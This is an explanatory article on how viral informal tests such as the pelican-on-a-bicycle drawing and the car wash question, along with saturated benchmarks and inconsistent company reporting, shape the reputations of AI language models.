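# Viral single-task tests, benchmark saturation and the reputations of AI models

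## Benchmarks, informal tests and a model's reputation

A viral test of an AI model is a single task, usually one short prompt, that many people try on a new model before sharing the results on social media. Researchers and companies also compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. Both affect a model's reputation, and viral tests have become more influential as the best models' benchmark scores have become too close to rank them. Most of these models are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and what a test can show about one depends partly on how it produces an answer.

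### From prompt to answer

A prompt is the text a user gives the model, such as a question or an instruction, perhaps with a document attached. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To write an answer, it scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position, selects one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process on the longer text until the answer is complete. A run is one answer from one model to one prompt.

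The selection involves chance. Under the most common method, temperature sampling, which *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) sets out, a token $i$ with score $z_i$ comes next with probability

$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and $T$, the temperature, is an adjustable setting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has to answer either "walk" or "drive", and that "walk" gets a score of 2 and "drive" a score of 1. At $T = 1$ the answer is "walk" with probability 0.73 and "drive" with probability 0.27. Halving the temperature raises "walk" to 0.88, and doubling it lowers "walk" to 0.62. So if a hundred people put the same question to this model at $T = 1$, roughly 73 of them would get one answer and 27 the other, and each could honestly post a screenshot of it. Real answers are longer than one word. Since every selected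 token becomes part of the input for the next, an early difference carries forward, and a drawing that takes thousands of tokens has thousands of places to turn out otherwise.

Even at a temperature of zero, where the model always takes the top-scoring token, its answers to the same prompt can differ. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the cause to arithmetic. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions affects the sum. For example, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, but subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. That size depends on how busy the service is, which a user can't control. When two tokens are nearly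 tied, a tiny shift in their scores can be enough to change which one the model picks.

Other differences between runs are deliberate. Many current models write out their working before they answer, and users can often set how much of this "reasoning" the model does. When the programmer and blogger Simon Willison got access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, he gave it the same drawing prompt at five reasoning levels (*The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting*, 2026). The five drawings were visibly different, and the best came from the highest level. A full description of any of these drawings would therefore include the reasoning level and the exact version of the model, as well as the name "Astra".

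### Benchmarks, scores and leaderboards

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The simplest benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions, and the score is the percentage the model answers correctly. MMLU-Pro, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, offers ten possible answers to each question. One Useful Thing's *Giving your AI a Job Interview*, a newsletter essay on choosing models, cites two MMLU-Pro questions, one on the approximate mean cranial capacity of *Homo erectus* and one on the place named in the title of a 1979 live album by the rock band Cheap Trick. Other benchmarks set open-ended tasks that have no single correct answer, such as writing an essay or a report. For these, evaluators write a grading guide, which human experts or another language model apply.

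A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their scores on one or more benchmarks. It makes percentage scores look more like measurements of length or weight than they are. One Useful Thing points out that nobody knows whether moving from 84% to 85% on a given test is as hard as moving from 40% to 41%. It is also unclear what a correct answer to a question about the rock band Cheap Trick reveals about a model.

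A benchmark has a protocol. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of governments that includes the United States, Japan and Kenya. Its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), uses "protocol" to mean the full set of procedures in an evaluation: which items to include, how to format the prompts, how to query the model and how to score its responses. The guidance also recommends running each item several times, reporting the uncertainty of the result and keeping full logs so that others can find out exactly what happened. Plenty of published benchmark results fall short of this, but they can at least be judged against a procedure.

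### The pelican and the car wash

An informal test has no such protocol. Someone tries a prompt, or puts two models side by side, and judges the answers by eye. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) defines the most personal form of this, "vibe-testing", as users adapting both the prompts they try and the criteria by which they judge the answers. For example, a novelist might ask a new model to continue a paragraph and judge the style, while a programmer might give it last week's bug and check whether the fix would fit into the rest of the code.

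In a viral test, people copy a prompt instead of making up their own, so thousands of them ask the same thing and their results look comparable. But they still choose their own settings, number of attempts and standard for a good answer, and they choose which results to post.

Two viral tests serve as running examples. The older is a request that Willison (2024), in *Pelicans on a bicycle*, gave to 16 models:

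> Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle

SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics) is a format for pictures written in code. One line might place a circle of a certain radius at certain coordinates, and another might join two points with a stroke; a web browser reads the lines and draws the picture. A model that can output only text can therefore draw, but it has to work out in numbers where everything goes. Unless the surrounding software renders the code and passes the image back, the model has no picture to correct. One early attempt by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was two circles joined by a triangle, with a bird on top whose beak resembled a yellow banana. Willison's praise for a later drawing in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (2025) gives a fair idea of what people look for: spokes, a correctly shaped frame and long legs that reach the pedals.

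The other example is a question about a car wash. In the version in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), a person wants to get a car washed, says the car wash is 50 metres from home, and asks, "Do you think I should drive or walk there?" The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there to be washed. Because the walk is so short, a model can easily treat the question as one about convenience and recommend walking. Screenshots of models doing so made the question famous. Other versions circulate, including one that puts the car wash 100 feet away.

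Both tests are popular, but they differ in two ways. A model guessing at random would get the car wash question right half the time, but it could not draw a passable pelican that way. The car wash question also has a correct answer, while pelican drawings can only be judged better or worse, and people disagree about them.

### Why a reputation matters

A model's reputation is what buyers, software developers and the public believe about its general capability, meaning how well it does across a wide range of tasks. Few users can try every new model on their own work, so most rely on other people's judgments. If those judgments are wrong, users may pay for a model that does their particular job badly, or pass over one that would have done it well. One Useful Thing compares choosing a model to hiring, and argues that even small differences between models compound for an organisation, since the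 same model may handle thousands of tasks or advise hundreds of employees.

Companies choose models partly by public benchmarks, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) expects good evaluation practice to inform these decisions. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* names procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the readers of evaluation reports. Informal results reach some of the same people more directly. Castillo (2026) writes in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* that Willison's pelicans are often among the most upvoted comments when Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, discusses a new model. He adds that, with billions of dollars at stake, a strong drawing could help to persuade users.

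A weak result on a viral test can draw a public response from senior management faster than most benchmark scores would. In early December 2026, people online mocked an animation of a pelican on a bicycle made by a model that China Telecom, a large state-owned telephone company, had developed itself. According to *中国电信自研AI生成鹈鹕骑车翻车！高管承认有短板* (2026), a report on the Chinese portal Sina (新浪网), an executive publicly acknowledged that the model's 3D animation was not yet stable enough and promised a much improved version for the start of the following month.

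### Once, reliably, and on other tasks

Arguments over results like this one tend to conflate three questions: whether the model did the task this time, whether it does the task reliably, and whether its success or failure is evidence about other tasks. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes a social media user who wrote: "Forget the Turing test if an LLM can't pass the car wash test." (The Turing test asks whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation.) The user draws a conclusion about machine intelligence from a few wrong answers, without addressing whether the models fail reliably or whether the failure is evidence about other tasks. The people who replied that the question was stupid and unclear were disputing whether the test was fair, which is separate from whether the models had failed it.

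A complete transcript mostly settles whether a model did a task on a particular occasion. A screenshot is less reliable because it often leaves out the model's exact version, its reasoning setting and whatever the user typed beforehand. For the pelican test, people must also decide what counts as having done the task.

Reliability is a property of many runs. If a model answers the car wash question correctly with probability $p$, then $p$ is what a user who depends on the model would like to know, and one run shows only a single draw from it. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, separate this from capability with a measure of consistency. They run a task several times, take the share of successes $\hat{p}$, and compute

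$$(2\hat{p} - 1)^2$$

The result is 1 if the model always succeeds, 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time, and 1 again if it always fails, because a model that always fails is also predictable. A success rate of 70% gives only 0.16. If someone runs the task just once, $\hat{p}$ must be either 0 or 1 and the formula always returns perfect consistency, so a single screenshot cannot measure consistency. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from the same research group, says that a single success may be luck. The group's definition of reliability also covers rewording. A model that handles the car wash question when the user says "walk" but fails when the user says "go on foot" does not do the task reliably in any useful sense.

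Evidence about how a model will do on other tasks is the hardest to get, whether from benchmarks or from the pelican test. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on the particular questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, or performance across all similar questions. The two can differ, and estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because the questions in the set are only a sample. One can say roughly what a benchmark's questions are sampled from, but it is much less clear which questions are "similar" to the one about the car wash. They might be questions about short journeys, questions with an unstated purpose, or trick questions in general. Researchers also describe the car wash question differently. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* treats it as a problem of commonsense reasoning, while Marina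 Danilevsky, a researcher interviewed by IBM, regards such challenges as tests of whether a model can work out what the user intends.

Repeating a test more times does not remove this difficulty. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Validity* describes a hypothetical coding benchmark whose rankings barely change when it is repeated. Its questions come from a popular programming-tutorial site, and the top models are those whose training data included that site. The conclusion that these models can code is false despite the reproducible scores, because the benchmark has measured memory of particular solutions. Similarly, a model could answer the car wash question correctly in all of a thousand runs because the answer was all over its training data, and still recommend that someone with a broken bicycle walk to the repair shop without it.

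In the exchange over China Telecom's pelican, the critics and the company addressed different questions. The critics saw a failure and judged the model by it. The company responded about the stability of the model's 3D animation output, which is most naturally read as a statement about reliability. It did not address how good the model is at anything else.

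## How benchmarks stop separating the best models

GPQA Diamond is a benchmark of 198 multiple-choice questions in chemistry, physics and biology. Experts with PhDs answer only 65% of them correctly. *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a results page from Artificial Analysis, which tests models from many developers, ranks OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first with 96.3%. The best model from any other company, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, scores 95.3%.

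GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so one percentage point is about two questions. If those questions are a random sample of all possible questions about graduate-level science, two equally good models could easily score two points apart by luck. So nobody can tell from these scores which model is better at science, even if the testers followed the protocol perfectly. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its main index in September 2026 because the benchmark was saturated.

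### What counts as saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are so close that the differences could be noise, and are also near the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. This is stricter than common usage, in which people often call a benchmark saturated as soon as scores reach the nineties. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, likewise stresses that no particular score marks saturation. It depends on how close the leading models' scores are to each other.

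If the top models tie well below the maximum score, Akhtar and colleagues call the benchmark stagnated. Five models stuck at 40% may all lack the same skill, or the test may be too noisy to tell them apart. A stagnated benchmark can become useful again when someone trains a model that has the missing skill.

The highest achievable score on a benchmark is often below 100%, because a model loses the mark for a correct answer when the answer key is wrong. Even carefully made benchmarks contain mistakes. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI released a new version of its FrontierMath problems, and the changelog of *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones.

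Some tasks may also have an inherently lower ceiling. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) compared saturation across types of task. The highly saturated maths benchmarks all had near-perfect top scores. Most of the writing benchmarks had top scores well below the maximum, yet all but one of them were highly saturated too. Majumdar attributes this to good writing depending partly on the reader's taste, which the prompt doesn't contain. Inconsistent grading could produce the same pattern, though, and we can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

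Saturation is also different from reaching human level. On GPQA Diamond, models scoring 70% and 85% would both beat the PhD experts, but the benchmark would still separate them easily. Akhtar and colleagues leave human performance out of their definition for this reason, and because human scores are often missing or measured inconsistently.

### Calculating the index

Akhtar and colleagues turn their definition into a number between 0 and 1, which anyone can compute from a leaderboard and the number of questions. The calculation starts with the uncertainty of a single score. For a model that gets a fraction $s$ of $n$ questions right, they estimate the standard error as

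$$SE(s) \approx \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = n^{0.5}$$

The textbook formula has $n$ in the denominator. They use its square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. With the full $n$, the largest benchmarks would have such small errors that they would rarely count as saturated.

The next step is to compare the best score, $s_1$, with the fifth best, $s_5$. Both are uncertain, so the error of the gap combines the two:

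$$SE_{\Delta} \approx \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}$$

Dividing the gap by its error gives $R$, the size of the gap in units of noise, and the saturation index $S$ follows from it:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE_{\Delta}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

An exact tie gives $S = 1$, and $S$ falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the noise. The categories are "very low" (below 0.01), "low" (up to 0.3), "moderate" (up to 0.7), "high" (up to 0.9) and "very high". A benchmark counts as saturated if $S$ is 0.7 or higher.

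Suppose the best model scores 94% and the fifth 91% on 1,000 questions. The effective sample size is $\sqrt{1000} \approx 31.6$, so

$$SE_{\Delta} \approx \sqrt{\frac{0.0564 + 0.0819}{31.6}} \approx 0.066, \qquad R \approx \frac{0.03}{0.066} \approx 0.45, \qquad S \approx 0.81$$

That is high saturation, but with the full 1,000 back in the formula, the error shrinks to 0.012, $R$ rises to 2.55 and $S$ drops to about 0.0015, which is "very low". The fifth model is then worse than the first by the usual 95% standard, which requires a gap of at least 1.96 standard errors. So the same leaderboard can look saturated or clearly separated depending on the exponent, and 0.5 is a practical compromise.

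Akhtar and colleagues checked how much this matters. When they used the full number of questions, the order of the 60 benchmarks from least to most saturated stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks kept their category. When they ignored test size, the correlation was 0.88 and 23.3% kept their category. When they compared the first model with the third instead of the fifth, 48.3% did. Most changes were to a neighbouring category, but I would still trust a comparison of how saturated two benchmarks are more than any count of saturated benchmarks.

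The paper's own worked cases show how the index behaves:

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth (points) | $R$ | $S$ | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.92 | Very high |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.99 | Very high |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.51 | 0.77 | High |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.78 | 0.55 | Moderate |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 1.23 | 0.22 | Low |

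LiveBench has the highest index in the table, although its top models scored only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues take the best score so far as the ceiling, so their formula has no separate term for it. The index therefore measures how close the top scores are, whether they are high or low, and some of the benchmarks it marks as saturated fit the paper's own definition of stagnated. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions, is in the "low" category, but its $R$ is 1.23. That is below 1.96, so under the paper's cautious error estimate even an 11-point gap doesn't reliably separate first place from fifth.

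### Sixty benchmarks compared

To find out which benchmarks saturate, Akhtar and colleagues went through 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring and current leaderboards, then added others to fill gaps. Twenty-three researchers annotated the resulting 60 benchmarks, and the analysis used 14 properties related to saturation, such as age, number of questions and answer format.

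They tested six hypotheses. They expected faster saturation in benchmarks that had public test questions, were only in English, had machine-generated questions, used closed answer formats such as multiple choice, were older and more popular, or were built from templates.

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 in the very high category. Age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation in a regression that considered the properties together. The link between a benchmark's popularity, measured by citations, and its saturation was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for age.

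The evidence on age is weaker than the summary suggests. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the average index rose from 0.51 to 0.60. This trend in the raw groups was not statistically significant, so the evidence for an age effect comes mainly from the regression, which tries to separate the effects of many overlapping properties using only 60 benchmarks. Age could plausibly matter because developers keep optimising against the same fixed target, but the study didn't test that.

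The result for test size is partly built into the formula. With the earlier scores of 94% and 91%, the index is 0.94 for 100 questions and 0.52 for 10,000, though the models haven't changed. More questions make it easier to detect a real difference, which is a good reason to write longer tests, but the correlation doesn't show that models take longer to master them.

Akhtar and colleagues tested whether public benchmarks saturate faster than private ones and found no meaningful difference. The finding has attracted attention because it goes against the common advice to keep questions secret, which many evaluators follow so that models can't learn the answers in advance.

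The study found no benefit from secrecy, but it had little chance of detecting one because its sample contained only four private benchmarks, alongside 56 public ones. If secrecy made no difference and each private benchmark had the same 48% chance of being saturated as the sample as a whole, there would be about a 7% chance that none of the four was saturated. Even that result would have missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. A private test can also protect against memorised answers even when the best models tie on it.

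Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average, which could explain the difference. Benchmarks with closed and open answer formats were about equally saturated, as were those with templated and non-templated questions. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others at comparable ages. This is the most encouraging result for test designers, although age differences between the groups make the cause uncertain.

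### When a tie is good news

Sometimes the top models tie because they can all do the task. Akhtar and colleagues regard saturation near the ceiling as a sign of real progress when the benchmark is a good test of a well-defined skill. A buyer who needs exactly that skill can then choose among the leaders by price or speed. But it is a mistake to take the tie as proof that the models are equally good at everything the benchmark was supposed to represent.

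A coarse scoring rule can hide differences between models' answers to the same benchmark. *SEAL* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) took four benchmarks, covering code, school maths, general knowledge and software tool use, and picked eight models with close scores on each. It kept the models' existing answers and changed only the grading. A language model compared answers two at a time in a knockout tournament, using a checklist that became more detailed in later rounds.

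One programming task was to write a function that checks whether numbers are integers. The original checklist had only a vague item about details that the tests didn't cover. The refined checklist included specific items, such as whether the code rejected 3.0, which equals a whole number but doesn't have an integer type in the programming language. These items revealed differences between answers that had looked equally good.

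The tournament's rankings closely matched those from comparing every pair of answers, with correlations between 0.83 and 1.00. It produced the same winner as the full comparison on each of the four benchmarks, while the original scores didn't identify that winner on any of them. The answers therefore contained differences that the usual scoring didn't capture, but this doesn't show that the new rankings are right, because the full comparison also relied on a language model's judgment. When every model solves a maths problem correctly, a judge may be rewarding a style of explanation that users don't care about.

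Stricter scoring can also keep the best models well below the maximum score. GDP.pdf, which Artificial Analysis added to its index when it removed GPQA Diamond, tests whether models can answer questions about long professional documents. It has 1,275 grading criteria across 100 documents, and a model gets credit for a task only if it meets every criterion. GPT-6 Astra leads with 33.2%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has 26.2%.

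The all-or-nothing rule is a large part of why those scores are so low. If each document has one task with about 13 criteria, a model that independently met each criterion 92% of the time would complete only about a third of the tasks. The standard error of the gap between the two models would be about 6 points, close to the actual gap of 7. A hard benchmark with few tasks can therefore leave plenty of room for improvement and still be hard to use for ranking the best models.

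### One model at the top

Company announcements often call a benchmark "saturated" when a single model can answer nearly all of its questions. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), applies the word to a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level maths problems. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that Astra then solved the last remaining problem and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. By then, AI had solved every problem at least once.

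This is an extraordinary result, but it differs from a tie among the top models. The benchmark would still separate Astra from a rival that scored 80%, but it can no longer show how much better Astra's successor is. Epoch AI has since moved to unsolved problems. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a benchmark of 68 mathematical questions that were still open in August 2026.

The same announcement reports 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive games. That score depends heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to a task and manages its tools and memory. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's harness and 62.7% with the standard one, which is the same for every provider. Claims that ARC-AGI-3 is saturated therefore need to specify the harness, because Astra still has plenty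 of room to improve with the standard one.

### The scores companies choose to publish

Even a benchmark that separates models well is of little use for comparing two companies if only one reports a score. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the benchmarks that 11 major developers highlighted when announcing 139 models during 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared for only one model.

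The most popular benchmark was AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition maths problems, which appeared in 46.8% of the announcements analysed. GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench came next. The fifteenth most popular benchmark appeared in only 16%.

Companies also described the same benchmark differently. LiveCodeBench's creators present it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it did so. Others listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence" between releases. Two companies' "reasoning" scores may therefore come from unrelated tests.

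Together with the saturation results, this makes it hard for buyers to compare the best models. Among the benchmarks that many companies report, GPQA Diamond no longer separates the leaders, LiveCodeBench was already highly saturated in Akhtar and colleagues' data, and AIME 2025 has so few problems that each is worth 3.3 points. Many of the remaining scores are on benchmarks for which no rival has reported a result.

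Baack and colleagues argue that companies use benchmarks to tell a story of progress and position themselves in the market. Their data fit that account but can't establish why a company chose a particular test. Some of the variety in tests must also come from differences between the products, since the study included models that make images, audio and video as well as text. The study also covered only one year of public announcements and left out the longer technical documents, where companies may report more results.

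When two companies do report the same benchmark, they may have run it differently. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, looked at the figures from a week in which Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had a higher reported score than GPT-6 on multi-step programming tasks, with Claude Fable 5.1 far behind. Marie warns against taking these scores at face value because companies publish so little about their prompts, tools and harnesses.

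Benchmark articles rarely give readers the information they need to tell whether models are tied. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review by Bean and colleagues, which found that only 16% of 445 benchmark articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

When scores tie or can't be compared, other evidence can have more influence on a model's reputation, and drawings and trick questions are easy to get. Saturation has plausibly pushed people towards informal tests, but this is an inference. Akhtar and colleagues didn't study informal testing, and Baack and colleagues looked only at what companies announced. Users may distrust benchmark scores for other reasons, or may simply enjoy the pelican drawings. People might share the drawings just as eagerly if benchmarks ranked every model perfectly, because anyone can make one in a minute and see at a glance whether the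 bird is on the bicycle.

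## How people test models informally and how the results spread

People often test a new model themselves, or "vibe-test" it, to find out whether it will help with their own work. A benchmark may not measure this, even if it ranks models well. In a survey of 51 people by Itzhak and colleagues, 82% had vibe-tested a model, and 86% had come across one that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested.

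Respondents most often tested models by trying tasks from their own work and by comparing two models' answers side by side. Some kept a few favourite prompts for every new model, and some repeated a prompt to see whether the answer stayed the same. Respondents said they judged answers by correctness (92%), clarity (59%) and fit with their workflow (41%). They most often named workflow and style as things benchmarks fail to measure.

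These figures describe enthusiasts. The researchers recruited volunteers through social media. Of the 51 who took part, 92% used AI every day and only about three had no technical background. The 82% is also unsurprising because the survey described vibe-testing so broadly that almost anyone who has tried a model on a task of their own would qualify.

The 86% is more interesting but easy to overinterpret. Respondents needed to have come across only one such model, and the question didn't cover whether the scores or the feeling proved the better guide. A model can feel worse than its scores because the scores are inflated, the user's work is unusual, or the user happened to get a few poor runs.

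### What informal testers look at

Itzhak and colleagues also collected 40 public comparisons of models from blogs, forums, news sites and YouTube. They used two language models to pick out each test and the criteria behind each judgment, then checked the results by hand. According to a footnote, they chose those two models by vibe-testing. From the checked results, they identified seven ways testers vary the prompt and eleven aspects of how testers judge the answers.

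In one comparison, the consumer technology site Tom's Guide asked models for an explanation that drew on cooking and suited a non-technical audience. The prompt reflects choices such as the setting, the reader and the difficulty of the explanation. The reviewer's comments included "highly intuitive" and "detailed, methodical". Another reviewer could agree with both descriptions and still prefer the other model, because some readers don't want a methodical answer to a simple question.

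The 40 comparisons are probably better than the average post about a model, because to be included, a report had to name the models, describe at least one concrete prompt or task, and explain its judgment in words. Plenty of posts only call a model brilliant or useless, and we can't estimate from this collection how common those are.

### Changing the user changes the winner

If people judge models by their own needs, two people could reasonably disagree about which model is better. Itzhak and colleagues tested this with 100 short programming problems from the MBPP+ benchmark and four invented users, ranging from a beginner to an advanced developer. A language model rewrote each problem the way each user might have asked it. As a control, they also made neutral rewordings that added nothing about the user, for example by putting "Perform the following task:" in front.

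GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model also developed by OpenAI, then answered every version. If only one model's code passed the benchmark's tests, that model won. Otherwise, language models compared the answers on qualities such as clarity and tone, taking the invented user's point of view and weighting each quality by that user's priorities. The table shows how often GPT-5.1 won.

| Invented user | Original prompt | Neutral rewording | Rewritten for the user |
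|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

The judges took the beginner's point of view in all three columns of the first row, so only the prompt changed. The researchers read the answers and found that GPT-5.1 tended to be brief and go straight to the solution, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote long explanations like a tutor's. The original prompt didn't indicate that the user was a beginner. Much of the jump from 3% to 77% may therefore reflect how well GPT-5.1 adapts once the prompt reveals who is asking. That is useful to know, and a benchmark of bare programming problems can't measure it.

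The effect of rewriting the prompts varied a lot. Rewriting them for the advanced developer helped GPT-OSS-20B. For the beginner, the larger of two Alibaba Qwen3 models beat the smaller one 54% of the time with or without rewriting, but rewriting raised GPT-5.1's win rate against the older GPT-4o from 9% to 94%.

The direction of these results is more believable than their size. GPT-5.1, GPT-OSS-20B and a Qwen model judged the match between GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B, so both contestants helped to judge themselves. Six graduate students checked the judging method on 32 comparisons, none of which came from this match. On the original prompts, the students agreed with the language models 89% of the time. Only eight comparisons used rewritten prompts. Agreement on those was lower, and the researchers call the result inconclusive. The students' check therefore supports the method behind the 3% reasonably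 well, but it doesn't confirm the kind of judgment behind the 77%.

Rewriting a prompt also changed its length, context and constraints at once, so it is hard to tell which of these influenced the judges. The researchers collected only one answer per prompt, and every task was a short coding problem with no follow-up conversation. The experiment gives good reason to ask who tested a model and for what, but it doesn't show how often real users would reverse a benchmark's ranking.

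### A pleasant personality can look like intelligence

Style matters to people who read a model's answers all day, but it can distort their view of the model's ability. Willison quotes the writer Thane Ruthenis, who argues that developers can easily improve a model's results in "vibe checks" of intelligence by giving it a better personality. Ruthenis suspects this explains most of the affection for an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which seemed much more appealing than OpenAI's models of the time.

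Ruthenis had also been fooled at first by summaries from Deep Research, a tool that writes research reports. They seemed intelligent and dense with information, but as Ruthenis became more familiar with them, most of the text turned out to be ordinary low-quality AI writing.

This is one person's experience and a guess about other people's, but the mechanism is plausible, because a reader notices a confident, well-organised style within seconds, whereas checking a research summary can take hours. It is hard to rule out by asking people, because the 92% in the survey who said they judged answers by correctness may sincerely have tried to and may still have found a fluent answer more convincing.

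Users can avoid part of the problem by separating their preference for a model from their judgment of its intelligence. After a few days, they are well placed to say which model they prefer working with, but enjoying a model's company is poor evidence of its general capability. Ruthenis's change of mind also suggests that people should trust their impression after a month more than their impression on launch day, when most public judgments appear.

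### When users noticed a real fault

The best case for taking informal reports seriously comes from August and early September 2025, when users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the decline initially looked like normal variation in performance. Anthropic later confirmed that three separate bugs in the systems that run its models had intermittently made their output worse.

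The bugs produced different symptoms. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have. Anthropic admitted that it took too long to notice the problems.

Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, relayed Anthropic's dates for two bugs. One affected "a small percentage" of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and its impact grew from 29 August. The other affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic had already reported faults that affected its larger Opus 4 and 4.1 models for 56.5 hours. The company's incident log, *Model output quality* (Anthropic, 2025), added another model, Opus 3, on 12 September. Anthropic closed the incident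 five days later and published a technical account.

A small percentage of requests can still reach a lot of users. Suppose that 1% of answers are degraded, and that the faults strike requests independently. Someone who sends 50 requests then has a probability of

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39$$

of getting at least one bad answer. The other 61% of such users see nothing wrong and may honestly reply that the model is fine. From outside, this is very hard to tell apart from the ordinary differences between runs. No single screenshot could have settled the matter, but a growing number of complaints over several weeks was a reason for Anthropic to look.

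A benchmark score from the model's release would not have revealed this fault, which came from how the company was running the model that month. Users were in effect testing the service continuously, on a far wider range of tasks than any benchmark contains. Repeating a benchmark every day could also catch such a fault, if the test requests pass through the same servers as everyone else's.

Users were less reliable about the cause. Anthropic felt it had to deny that it ever lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and blamed the bugs alone. People outside the company could tell that answers were worse, but they couldn't inspect the servers, so they still have to take the company's word for the explanation.

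This episode is well known because Anthropic found a fault, so it doesn't show that such complaints are usually right. Estimating how reliable they are would also require counting the times users insisted that a model had got worse when nothing had changed, and those cases rarely end with a detailed technical report.

### How the car wash question spread

Anthropic's users were mostly describing their own work, so others could not easily repeat what they had done. The car wash question spread so well partly because anyone could try it in under a minute.

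The test began in February 2026 with a post on the social network Mastodon by a user called Kevin. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that Kevin put the question to ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity, and that all four recommended walking. The post then reached Hacker News, where it received 1,499 points and 943 comments.

Much of that discussion was about what the mistake meant. Some commenters thought that language models can't infer the unstated requirements that people take for granted. Others connected it to the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI research about how a system can know which unstated facts matter. Commenters also discussed whether models can learn to cope with the loose way people normally talk.

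Other people then repeated the test. Ryan Allen published a small benchmark based on the question so that people could run it on many models. Jo had noticed that InterviewMate, an interview-coaching system, answered "drive" when ordinary chatbots answered "walk". Jo ran an experiment to find out which of the system's instructions made the difference. The resulting paper is dated 25 February, the same month as Kevin's post.

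People had changed the distance in the challenge by the time IBM covered it. Kevin put the car wash 50 metres away, Allen and Jo used 100 metres, and IBM's version used 100 feet (about 30 metres). Jo suspects that the longer distance makes "drive" slightly more natural and the question slightly easier. People who compare results may therefore have asked different questions without realising it.

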